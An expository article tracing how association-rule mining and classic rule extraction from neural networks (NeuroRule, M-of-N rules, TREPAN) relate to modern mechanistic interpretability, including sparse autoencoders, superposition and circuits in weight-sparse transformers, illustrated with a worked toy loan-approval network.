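# Contributions of pattern mining and knowledge discovery research to understanding neural networks

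## The two research traditions and the terms they use

Pattern mining is the search of large datasets for regularities that a person can read and check. It is part of knowledge discovery, a field of computer science named in 1989. At about the same time, machine learning researchers began to ask whether they could write out what a neural network had learned from its training data as a set of readable rules. This work is called rule extraction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (MI), a name that dates from 2020, try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. They now mostly study large language models, and their papers seldom mention the older work.

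### A small network and its table of activations

A neural network consists of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, numbers travel only forward, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples.

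Suppose that a very small network decides on loans. Its inputs are three facts about an applicant, each coded as 1 or 0: has a job, owns a home, has debts. It has four hidden units, which apply ReLU to these sums:

- A: 2 × job + home − debts − 0.5
- B: job + home − 2 × debts − 0.5
- C: 2 × debts − home − 0.5
- D: 2 × home − job − 0.5

The output unit adds the activations of A and B, then subtracts the activation of C and 0.75. If the result is above zero, the network approves the loan. Unit D has no connection to the output.

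For an applicant with a job, a home and no debts, unit A's activation is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. For an applicant with debts and nothing else, the sum is −1.5, so ReLU sets it to zero and the unit is inactive. The following table shows the results for every unit and six applicants, with "yes" wherever the activation is above zero.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
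| 1: job, home | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 2: job | yes | yes | no | no | approve |
| 3: job, debts | yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 4: home | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 5: home, debts | no | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| 6: debts | no | no | yes | no | refuse |

Replace the applicants by customers and the units by goods, and this is a table of shopping baskets.

### Itemsets, association rules and knowledge discovery

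The original application was shopping baskets. By the early 1990s, bar codes let shops store what each customer bought, and *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) set out how to search these records. It treated each purchase as a row of ones and zeros, with one column per item. An itemset is a set of items that occur together in a record. Its support is the number of records that contain all of its items. The 1993 paper used the fraction of records instead, which carries the same information. In the loan table, the itemset {A, B} has support 3, since both units are active on applicants 1, 2 and 4.

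An association rule X → Y links two itemsets. Its confidence is the share of records containing X that also contain Y, which equals the support of X and Y together divided by the support of X. In the 1993 paper's example rule, 90% of purchases with bread and butter also include milk. Reversing a rule can change its confidence. Among the loan applicants, A → B has a confidence of 3/4 and B → A has a confidence of 3/3.

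Neither support nor confidence is enough alone. The rule {A, D} → B has a confidence of 100%, but it is based on only two applicants. The rule D → A has a confidence of 67%, but A is active on 67% of all applicants, so knowing that D is active doesn't help us predict A. Agrawal and colleagues measured a rule's strength by its confidence and required a minimum support to exclude rules with too little data behind them.

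Their search first finds every itemset whose support reaches the chosen minimum, then divides supports to get the rules. The first step takes more computation because a thousand items, a modest number for a supermarket, allow 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations. The search is feasible because adding an item to a set can never raise its support. Units B and C are never active together, so the search can skip {A, B, C} and any other set that includes both. A year later, Agrawal and Srikant's *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* introduced algorithms that cut the running time by a factor of three on small problems and by more than ten on large ones.

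Even when counting is fast, the result can be hard to read because many itemsets are redundant. With a minimum support of 2, eight of the fifteen possible itemsets in the loan table qualify, but they describe only five different groups of applicants. For example, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D} all describe applicants 1 and 4. In a table with thousands of columns, this redundancy produces an overwhelming number of patterns, a problem known as the pattern explosion. One response is pattern set mining, which searches for a small set of patterns that is good as a whole. ExplaiNN, a method from 2021, does this for a network's activations.

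The wider field, knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), has a broader aim than counting. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, defined KDD as a process of finding "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". They used "data mining" for one step of that process, in which an algorithm lists patterns. This step follows the selection and cleaning of data and precedes the interpretation of the results. They warned that running the algorithms blindly easily leads to meaningless patterns. They also held that description (presenting patterns in a form people can understand) tends to matter more in KDD than prediction, whereas prediction comes first in much of machine learning.

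### Extracting rules from trained networks

Rule extraction began because neural networks could classify well but gave no explanation for their results. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work back to Stephen Gallant, who in the late 1980s built expert systems that used a neural network instead of the usual hand-written knowledge base, and needed a way to explain their conclusions to users. Gallant's routine derived if–then rules from a simple network. Many other methods followed, and by the mid-1990s they needed to be classified.

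*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) provided the taxonomy that most later surveys use. The taxonomy compares methods on five points, which *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists as the form of the rules, the method's "translucency", its portability to other networks and training regimes, the quality of the rules, and the computation required. Surveys sort methods mainly by translucency, which has three values and describes how far a method looks inside the network.

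**Decompositional** methods work from the weights and units. They find a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules from input to output. In the loan network, the weights of unit B make it active exactly when the applicant has no debts and has a job or a home. Whenever B is active, A is active and C is not, so the output is always above zero. The combined rule is IF no debts AND (job OR home) THEN approve. NeuroRule, a method from the mid-1990s, works this way after pruning the network.

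The rule gives the same answer as the network for all six applicants in the table. The network approves a seventh applicant, who has a job, a home and debts, but the rule refuses them. The network refuses applicant 3, who has the same yes/no pattern on A, B and C as the seventh. Only the sizes of their activations differ (A is 0.5 and C is 1.5 for one, and the reverse for the other). El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that decompositional methods assume discrete activation values after training. In this example, that assumption makes the rule wrong in one case out of eight.

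**Pedagogical** methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Three yes/no facts allow eight combinations, so one can try them all and find that the network approves whenever at least two of three conditions (a job, a home, no debts) hold. This is called an M-of-N rule. Thirty yes/no facts would allow more than a billion combinations, so a practical method has to select which combinations to try. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries the network and builds a decision tree from the answers.

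**Eclectic** methods examine a network's internals but extract rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes one such method, DEDEC, which uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance and then learns rules from only the important ones.

The scheme fitted feedforward networks best. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended it to other types, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state. Extraction from recurrent networks usually produces a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with a transition for each input symbol. Zhou reports that the extension added a fourth category, "compositional", for these methods because they neither build up rules unit by unit nor treat the network as a black box.

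The 1995 survey also fixed four criteria for judging the extracted rules:

- Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Over all eight possible applicants the decompositional rule above scores 7/8 and the M-of-N rule 8/8.
- Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. For loans, that would depend on who in fact repays.
- Consistency holds if rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
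- Comprehensibility is a matter of size: the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Fidelity and accuracy can conflict. If the network misjudges an applicant, a rule that copies the mistake gains fidelity and loses accuracy. Zhou concluded that researchers had mixed up two goals. They should ignore fidelity if they want a readable and reliable classifier and train a network only as a means to get one. If they want to know how a given network works, they should ignore accuracy, because rules that do better than the network cannot show how it arrives at its answers.

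Even perfect fidelity does not fully answer that second question. The M-of-N rule matches the loan network's output on every possible input, but none of the four hidden units computes the number of conditions met. Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity because it requires an explanation to match the computation the network performs, and it is the standard that matters in MI.

### Mechanistic interpretability

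Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published work on image-recognition networks in the online journal *Distill*. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team at the time. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, this paper, *Zoom In*, made three speculative claims that underlie much of the later work: that features, which correspond to directions, are the fundamental units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks.

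The term has since come to be used more widely and less precisely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and the word can also refer to a cultural movement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a strict definition, under which a mechanistic analysis must examine a model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them.

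**Features and superposition.** A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the loan network, units C and D each represent one feature, since C is active exactly when there are debts and D exactly when there is a home. Units in language models rarely correspond to a single feature like this. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a single unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. MI researchers call such units polysemantic. They therefore look for features in directions rather than in single units. The activations of a layer with d units form a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units.

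Researchers usually explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. In a layer with d units, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so, and a network can tolerate the slight interference. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic units can arise even where there are enough units for every feature.

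**Sparse autoencoders.** If features do overlap in this way, one needs a method to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Let h be the list of d activations on some input. The encoder turns it into a list z of m numbers, where m is much larger than d, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

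z = ReLU(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of the matrix W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the loss

L(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error: the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt activations, added up. The second adds up all feature strengths and multiplies the sum by a constant α, which the researcher chooses. Without it the SAE could reproduce its input perfectly and disentangle nothing. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

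For example, applicant 1 has activations (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0.5), and α is 0.1. If two features with strengths 2 and 1 reconstruct these activations as (2.4, 1.5, 0, 0.5), the loss is 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31. A perfect reconstruction from five features of strength 1 has a loss of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so training favours the first solution despite its small error.

Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so this loss penalizes the sum of the features' strengths instead. The SAE could lower this penalty without using fewer features by making all strengths tiny and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Even then, the penalty reduces the strengths of features that are clearly present. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping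 only the k largest entries of z.

For each token, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model has only a few active features out of thousands or millions, much as a till receipt lists only a few of the products a shop sells. Shu and colleagues mention a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates strongly on sycophantic praise.

**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The parts may be features or larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads that together help a language model learn from examples in its prompt. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that still reproduces a behaviour on chosen test inputs.

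The basic test of such a claim is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network and seeing what changes. With unit A set to zero, the loan network refuses applicants 2 and 4, whom it had approved. With unit D set to zero, no decision changes, since nothing connects D to the output. Yet in the table every applicant on whom A and D were both active got a loan, so a rule from {A, D} to approval would have a confidence of 100%. Unit C does feed the output, with a negative weight, but removing it changes none of the eight possible decisions, because debts already affect A and B. So even in a network with four hidden units, co-occurrence with an outcome does not establish a connection to the output, and a connection does not establish an effect on decisions. Barez and colleagues regard even an ablation that changes the output as much weaker evidence than a precise identification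 of the mechanism, since other parts may contribute to the same behaviour.

### Timeline

| Year | Knowledge discovery and rule extraction | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Gallant publishes a routine for extracting rules from a simple network | |
| 1989 | The first KDD workshop gives the field its name | |
| 1992 | Giles and colleagues extract finite-state automata from recurrent networks | |
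| 1993 | Agrawal and colleagues introduce association rule mining | |
| 1995 | Andrews and colleagues publish their taxonomy; Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN | |
| 1998 | Tickle and colleagues extend the taxonomy to recurrent networks | |
| 2004 | Zhou separates the two goals of rule extraction | |
| 2020 | | Olah and colleagues first use the term, in *Distill* |
| 2021 | ExplaiNN mines rules from network activations | Anthropic starts its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers |
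| 2022 | | Anthropic researchers study superposition in toy models |
| 2023 | El Mekkaoui and colleagues review 89 papers and find a peak in the 1990s, a decline and a recent revival | Researchers train SAEs on small language models |
| 2024 | | Anthropic and OpenAI apply SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 |
| 2026 | | Barez and colleagues survey the methods published up to the middle of the year |

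## Reading rules off a network's weights

Most decompositional methods treat each hidden and output unit as a statement that is true when the unit is active and false when it is inactive. A unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which is the negative of its bias. Its rule therefore has to cover the input combinations that bring the sum above the threshold.

### Subset search

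Unit B of the loan network is active when job + home − 2 × debts exceeds 0.5. Three conditions raise this sum: having a job, owning a home and having no debts. Subset search tests every subset of these conditions, assuming that the others do not hold. A job alone is not enough, because an applicant with a job, debts and no home has a sum of −1. A job and a home together guarantee a sum of only 0, which is still too low. A job and no debts guarantee 1, and so do a home and no debts. The search returns these last two combinations, which together form the rule for unit B in the previous section: no debts AND (job OR home).

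In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik pointed out in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that an exhaustive search of this kind would reproduce a network's behaviour but is impossible in practice. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, which is 8 for unit B, about a million for a unit with 20 inputs, and more than 10²⁶ for one with 87.

Once a subset is enough to activate the unit, every larger subset that contains it is enough too, so the search can skip those. This shortcut is similar to the one in itemset mining. But the number of smallest sufficient subsets can also grow exponentially. If a unit has 20 equal weights and any ten true inputs activate it, subset search has to return 184,756 separate rules. Researchers therefore limited the search with heuristics, which reduced accuracy somewhat. Towell and Shavlik found that the resulting rules tended to be repetitive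 and hard to interpret.

### M-of-N rules

They also noticed that many of these long rule sets were each a roundabout version of a single M-of-N rule. Their method looks for such rules directly. They illustrate it with a unit that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs 1, 3 and 6 have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1.

1. Group inputs with similar weights. This gives a heavy group of three and a light group of four.
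2. Replace each weight by the average of its group, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop any group that cannot affect whether the unit is active. One heavy input plus all four light ones gives 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two heavy inputs give 12.2 without any help. The light group never makes a difference, so it goes.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps have changed the network.
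5. Write the unit as a rule: 6.1 × (number of true inputs among 1, 3 and 6) > 10.9.
6. Remove the numbers where possible: at least 2 of inputs 1, 3 and 6.

Subset search would have returned three rules for this unit, one for each pair of heavy inputs. Step 3 is rarely this clear-cut. Usually the method goes through the training examples and drops the groups that are not needed to classify any example correctly.

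Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks that already had a readable structure. Their KBANN algorithm translates an expert's rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network that gives the same answers as the rules. It then adds links and trains the network on examples. Most units thus have a meaning before training, and the extraction assumes that training does not change that meaning much.

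The tests used two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts copying a gene, in stretches of DNA 57 bases long. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The experts' rules alone classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. On examples held back from training, the M-of-N rules made significantly fewer errors than the subset rules in both tasks. They also made fewer errors than EITHER, a program that revises rules without a neural network, on promoters, the only task it ran on. The M-of-N rules' error rate was no worse than the networks', while the subset rules' was significantly worse.

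Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction reduced overfitting, because the gap between training and test errors was smaller for the rules than for the networks. The rules may have been more accurate because they differed from the networks, since extraction averages weights, drops groups of them and retrains the thresholds. The experiments compared error rates but did not measure the rules' fidelity to the networks, so they support M-of-N extraction more strongly as a way to get a good classifier than as a way to find out how a particular network works.

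The promoter network had about 3,000 links. The method reduced it to eight rules for two regions of the DNA and one rule that combines the regions. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", and four of the eight rules are still weighted sums with a threshold. The method was limited to networks built from rules, because networks that start with random weights violate its assumptions. Alexander and Mozer extracted the same kind of expression, unit by unit, from conventional networks.

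### NeuroRule

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, also started from conventional networks, with the aim of finding regularities in databases. Their solution to the number of combinations was to remove most of the network before reading it. They tested it on artificial records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission, car and house value. In their main example, Function 2, a person belongs to Group A in three cases and to Group B otherwise:

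- under 40 with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000
- 40 to 59 with a salary of 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over with a salary of 25,000 to 75,000

The training set had 1,000 records with 5% noise. By design, people earning 75,000 or more received no commission, and everyone else received one.

The network needed yes/no inputs, so Lu and colleagues cut each numeric attribute into intervals. Salary became six inputs for increasing levels (at least 25,000, at least 50,000 and so on), and age became six inputs in steps of ten years. The network had 87 inputs (including a constant one for the thresholds), 4 hidden units and 2 output units, one for each group. Lu and colleagues report 386 links, although their formula, hidden units × (inputs + outputs), gives 356.

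Training minimised the classification error plus a penalty on the weights. One part of the penalty is close to 0 for a tiny weight and levels off for a large one, so it roughly counts the weights that are not tiny. The other part is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

The pruning rule is based on a limit on how much removing a link can change the network's output. Suppose a link with weight w connects an input to a hidden unit, and a link with weight v connects that unit to an output. Removing the input link changes the hidden activation by at most |w|, and so changes the sum at the output by at most |v × w|. The output function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the output changes by at most a quarter of that product. For example, if every output is within 0.35 of its target, the method can remove a link whose product is 0.4 or less, because the output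 then moves by at most 0.1 and stays on the correct side of 0.5. When no link has a small enough product, the algorithm removes the one with the smallest. It retrains the network after each round and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen level, here 90%.

The pruned network had 17 links, 7 inputs and 3 hidden units, and classified 96.3% of the training records correctly. Its remaining inputs concerned only salary, age and commission.

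With so few links, the main obstacle was that a hidden unit's activation could take any value between −1 and 1. The algorithm therefore clusters the activations by going through the training records and assigning each activation to the nearest cluster if it is at most 0.6 away, or else starting a new cluster. It then replaces every activation with its cluster's average and checks whether the network is still accurate enough. If not, it repeats the process with a smaller distance. For Function 2, the three hidden units ended up with 3, 2 and 3 possible values, which makes 18 combinations. The table gives the activation of the Group A output for each combination.

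| Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 = −1 | Hidden unit 3 = 0.24 | Hidden unit 3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | **1.00** | **0.93** | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | **0.92** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.89** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five combinations (in bold) lead to Group A. Three rules cover them, and one of these is that units 1, 2 and 3 have the values −1, 1 and −1. The last step replaces each hidden value by the inputs that produce it:

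- Unit 1 is −1 if the person receives a commission. It is also −1 if the person is 40 to 59, receives no commission and earns less than 125,000.
- Unit 2 is 1 if the person is 40 or over or earns at least 100,000.
- Unit 3 is −1 if the person receives no commission. It is also −1 if the person is 60 or over and earns at least 25,000.

If the person receives a commission, unit 3 can be −1 only for someone aged 60 or over who earns at least 25,000. That gives rule R2 below. If the person receives no commission, unit 1 requires an age of 40 to 59 and a salary below 125,000, which gives R3. The other hidden-unit rules give R1, R4 and a fifth rule requiring an age both under 40 and over 60, which Lu and colleagues discarded.

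| Rule for Group A | Conditions from the network | Equivalent age and salary |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | under 40, no commission, salary below 100,000 | under 40, 75,000 to 100,000 |
| R2 | 60 or over, commission, salary at least 25,000 | 60 or over, 25,000 to 75,000 |
| R3 | 40 to 59, no commission, salary below 125,000 | 40 to 59, 75,000 to 125,000 |
| R4 | under 40, commission, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | under 40, 50,000 to 75,000 |

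These four rules match Function 2 except for the exact end points of the intervals. Function 2 does not include commission, but the pruned network used it in place of the missing input "salary at least 75,000".

Rule 1 in the paper's final list is redundant. As derived, R1 and R4 cover different people, because R4 requires a commission and R1 rules it out. Rule 4 as printed omits the commission condition, so it covers everyone under 40 who earns between 50,000 and 100,000, including everyone under 40 whom Rule 1 covers. Rule 1 as printed also applies to people aged exactly 40, but Rule 3 covers them. Deleting Rule 1 would therefore change no classification and would leave three rules that match the three cases of the function. Noticing this requires knowing how commission depends on salary, information that is not in the rules.

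For comparison, Lu and colleagues ran C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees and can convert them into rules, on the same records. It produced 18 rules, 8 for Group A and 10 for Group B. Some used irrelevant attributes, such as house value and loan size. Another assigned people earning between 125,706 and 127,088 to Group A, which is wrong under Function 2. C4.5 was more accurate than the pruned network on the noisy training data (98.7% against 96.3%) but less accurate on the test data (96% against 100%), as one would expect if some of its rules fitted noise.

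Part of NeuroRule's advantage came from how the inputs were coded. Every boundary in Function 2 lies on an edge of the chosen intervals, so the network had the right cut-off points from the start. C4.5 had to estimate its cut-offs, such as 98,469, from noisy numbers. Across the eight functions that Lu and colleagues report, the pruned networks had higher test accuracy on three, C4.5 on four, and they tied on one. For Function 4, NeuroRule found five Group A rules and C4.5 found ten. But only two of NeuroRule's five were exactly right, and in a test with 10,000 records, another was correct for 78% of the people it assigned to Group A.

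### The difficulty of extraction and the size of the networks

NeuroRule avoids the exponential search only if pruning leaves each hidden unit with few inputs. When a unit still has too many, the algorithm trains a small extra network to predict the unit's cluster from those inputs, then prunes this network and extracts rules from it, repeating the process if necessary. Lu and colleagues needed this step for a genetics problem with 60 attributes.

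No fast method for extracting rules is likely to work for every network. Zhou reports that Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that in many cases it is NP-hard to extract rules, whether from a trained network or directly from the data. The running time of every known algorithm for an NP-hard problem grows exponentially in the worst case.

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that even checking a finished rule is hard. For networks with ReLU units, deciding whether an if–then rule or an M-of-N rule holds for every possible input is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but confirming that none exists can take exponential time with every known method. The proof starts from a list of logical clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and constructs a network whose output reaches 1 only when an input satisfies all of them. The rule "the output is always below 1"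 then holds exactly when no input satisfies every clause, and deciding that is a well-known hard problem. The result also applies to networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

These results concern the worst case. The pruned NeuroRule network has seven yes/no inputs, so one can check its rules against all 128 combinations. Some methods also avoid listing inputs one by one. Thrun's validity interval analysis, for example, propagates rule-like constraints through a network.

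The networks in this literature stayed small. The promoter network had 3,000 links, and the network for Function 2 had fewer than 400 before pruning, while a small language model has tens of millions of weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods from more than two decades of research suit only networks with few layers. Work has continued on networks of simple units. For example, *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) covers networks whose units are threshold functions.

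### Weight-sparse transformers

Some MI researchers also read weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) traces this work to the first papers on circuits. Researchers choose a behaviour, find the part of the network responsible for it and examine the weights in that part. Superposition makes this difficult in ordinary language models. If two units each help represent several features, the weight between them mixes the connections between all those features.

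Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this problem during training. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A unit with few connections has little scope to take part in many features at once.

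They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well. A node is a single unit, or one of the channels through which layers and attention heads pass numbers on. The search learns an on/off switch for every node by minimizing a combination of the task error and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation. At the same level of performance, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predict code equally well.

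The procedure resembles NeuroRule's in outline.

| Step | NeuroRule, 1995 | Weight-sparse transformers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Push weights towards zero in training | Penalty on the weights | Only the largest weights survive each step |
| Prune | Remove links, then retrain the weights | Switch off nodes for one task and leave the weights unchanged |
| Simplify the activations | Cluster them into two or three values | Reduce them to two values, as a separate test |
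| Read | Tabulate all combinations and substitute | Researchers trace the connections by hand |
| Check | Classification accuracy | Performance on the task, ablation and predictions about new inputs |
| What the result covers | The whole pruned network | One task |

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit is active on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's activation to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's activation to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the model and the quotation-mark units and head's channels. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could find such a circuit without choosing a task first.

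The tests of cause and effect go further than those in NeuroRule. The model still performs the task when every node outside a circuit is fixed at its average, but performance collapses when only the circuit's nodes are removed. Knowing the mechanism also allowed Gao and colleagues to predict errors. In the circuit that determines whether the model closes one bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model does close too few brackets after long nested lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability.

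Their test of simplified activations comes closest to NeuroRule's clustering. They replaced each node's activation in a circuit with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. Performance held up on many tasks, but the results varied a lot. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. NeuroRule's clustering would allow for this, since it gives each unit as many values as accuracy requires.

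NeuroRule's network also had units with more than one meaning. Its first hidden unit has the value −1 for everyone with a commission, but also for people without one who are aged 40 to 59 and earn less than 125,000. With three hidden units this wasn't a problem, because the table of 18 combinations covered every case. Forty units with two values each would have more than a trillion combinations. At the scale of a language model, researchers can't rely on such a table and need units that are meaningful on their own, so superposition became a central problem in MI, though it had not been one in rule extraction.

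### Whether the circuits match the model

NeuroRule retrains the network as it prunes, so its rules describe the retrained network rather than the original. Gao and colleagues leave the weights unchanged, but switching off most of the nodes can also produce a mechanism that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated their procedure on three English-language tasks and again found that sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, clearly so in two of the tasks.

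Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a set of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes changed roles after pruning. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned one.

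Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun ("him" or "her") matches the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences that paired a man with a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gives the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost always failed. During pruning, these circuits had matched the model's answers by a method the model was not using.

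Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is useful. Drori's experiments also differed from the original ones by setting the removed nodes to zero, a choice made because it gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that fixing the nodes at their averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not pass the strictest available test, in which activations with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable.

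Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim take a single weight, without choosing a task, and ask on which text it matters. They set the weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short conditions that might describe those places, each as a small Python function. One condition might be "the current word is a verb of speaking". To test a condition, they restore the weight only where the condition holds, which must undo at least 75% of the change in predictions. Restoring it only where the condition doesn't hold must undo at most 25%. The condition may apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a condition that is always true would pass.

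On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed reliably. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories and 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters, it was 0.4%. On the text from which the conditions came, even Pythia-70m had a rate of 12%. Sparse training thus makes single weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes.

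### Ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They have not been able to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

Pruning an ordinary model after training, as NeuroRule did, would take much less computation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on an image classifier by removing 70% or 90% of its weights and retraining it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. These circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average in the original model, and slightly more in the pruned models in the main comparison. The pruned models' circuits contained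 far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. Zhang's pruning left every node in place, whereas NeuroRule removed 80 of 87 inputs and one of four hidden units. NeuroRule could do so because its artificial problem depended on only two of nine attributes, and there is little reason to expect the same of a model that must recognise a thousand kinds of object.

Gao and colleagues propose using a sparse model to help interpret an ordinary one. They train the two side by side, along with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. In a first test, they changed the quotation-mark node in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had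 a weaker effect.

Sparse training may also be less necessary than superposition suggests. In the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the units in the feedforward layers of ordinary language models give circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. They used this result to trace circuits directly through individual units, the same parts that rule-extraction researchers had tried to write rules for.

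## Decision trees and state machines that imitate a network

A large network has too many weights for anyone to write a rule for each unit, but its outputs are easy to collect. Researchers can use these outputs to train a more readable model that imitates the network. This pedagogical approach works for any network they can run, whatever its structure.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN imitates a network with a decision tree. Ordinary tree programs such as C4.5 learn from a fixed set of examples. Each test in the tree divides the examples into smaller groups, so the tests near the bottom depend on very few of them. TREPAN avoids this shortage because the network can label any number of new inputs. It builds the tree as follows:

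1. Run the training examples through the network and use its outputs as their labels.
2. At each node, generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to that node, and label these with the network too. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before choosing a test.
3. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding conditions to form an M-of-N test.
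4. Next, split the node with the most fidelity to gain. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by 1 minus the tree's fidelity on those inputs.
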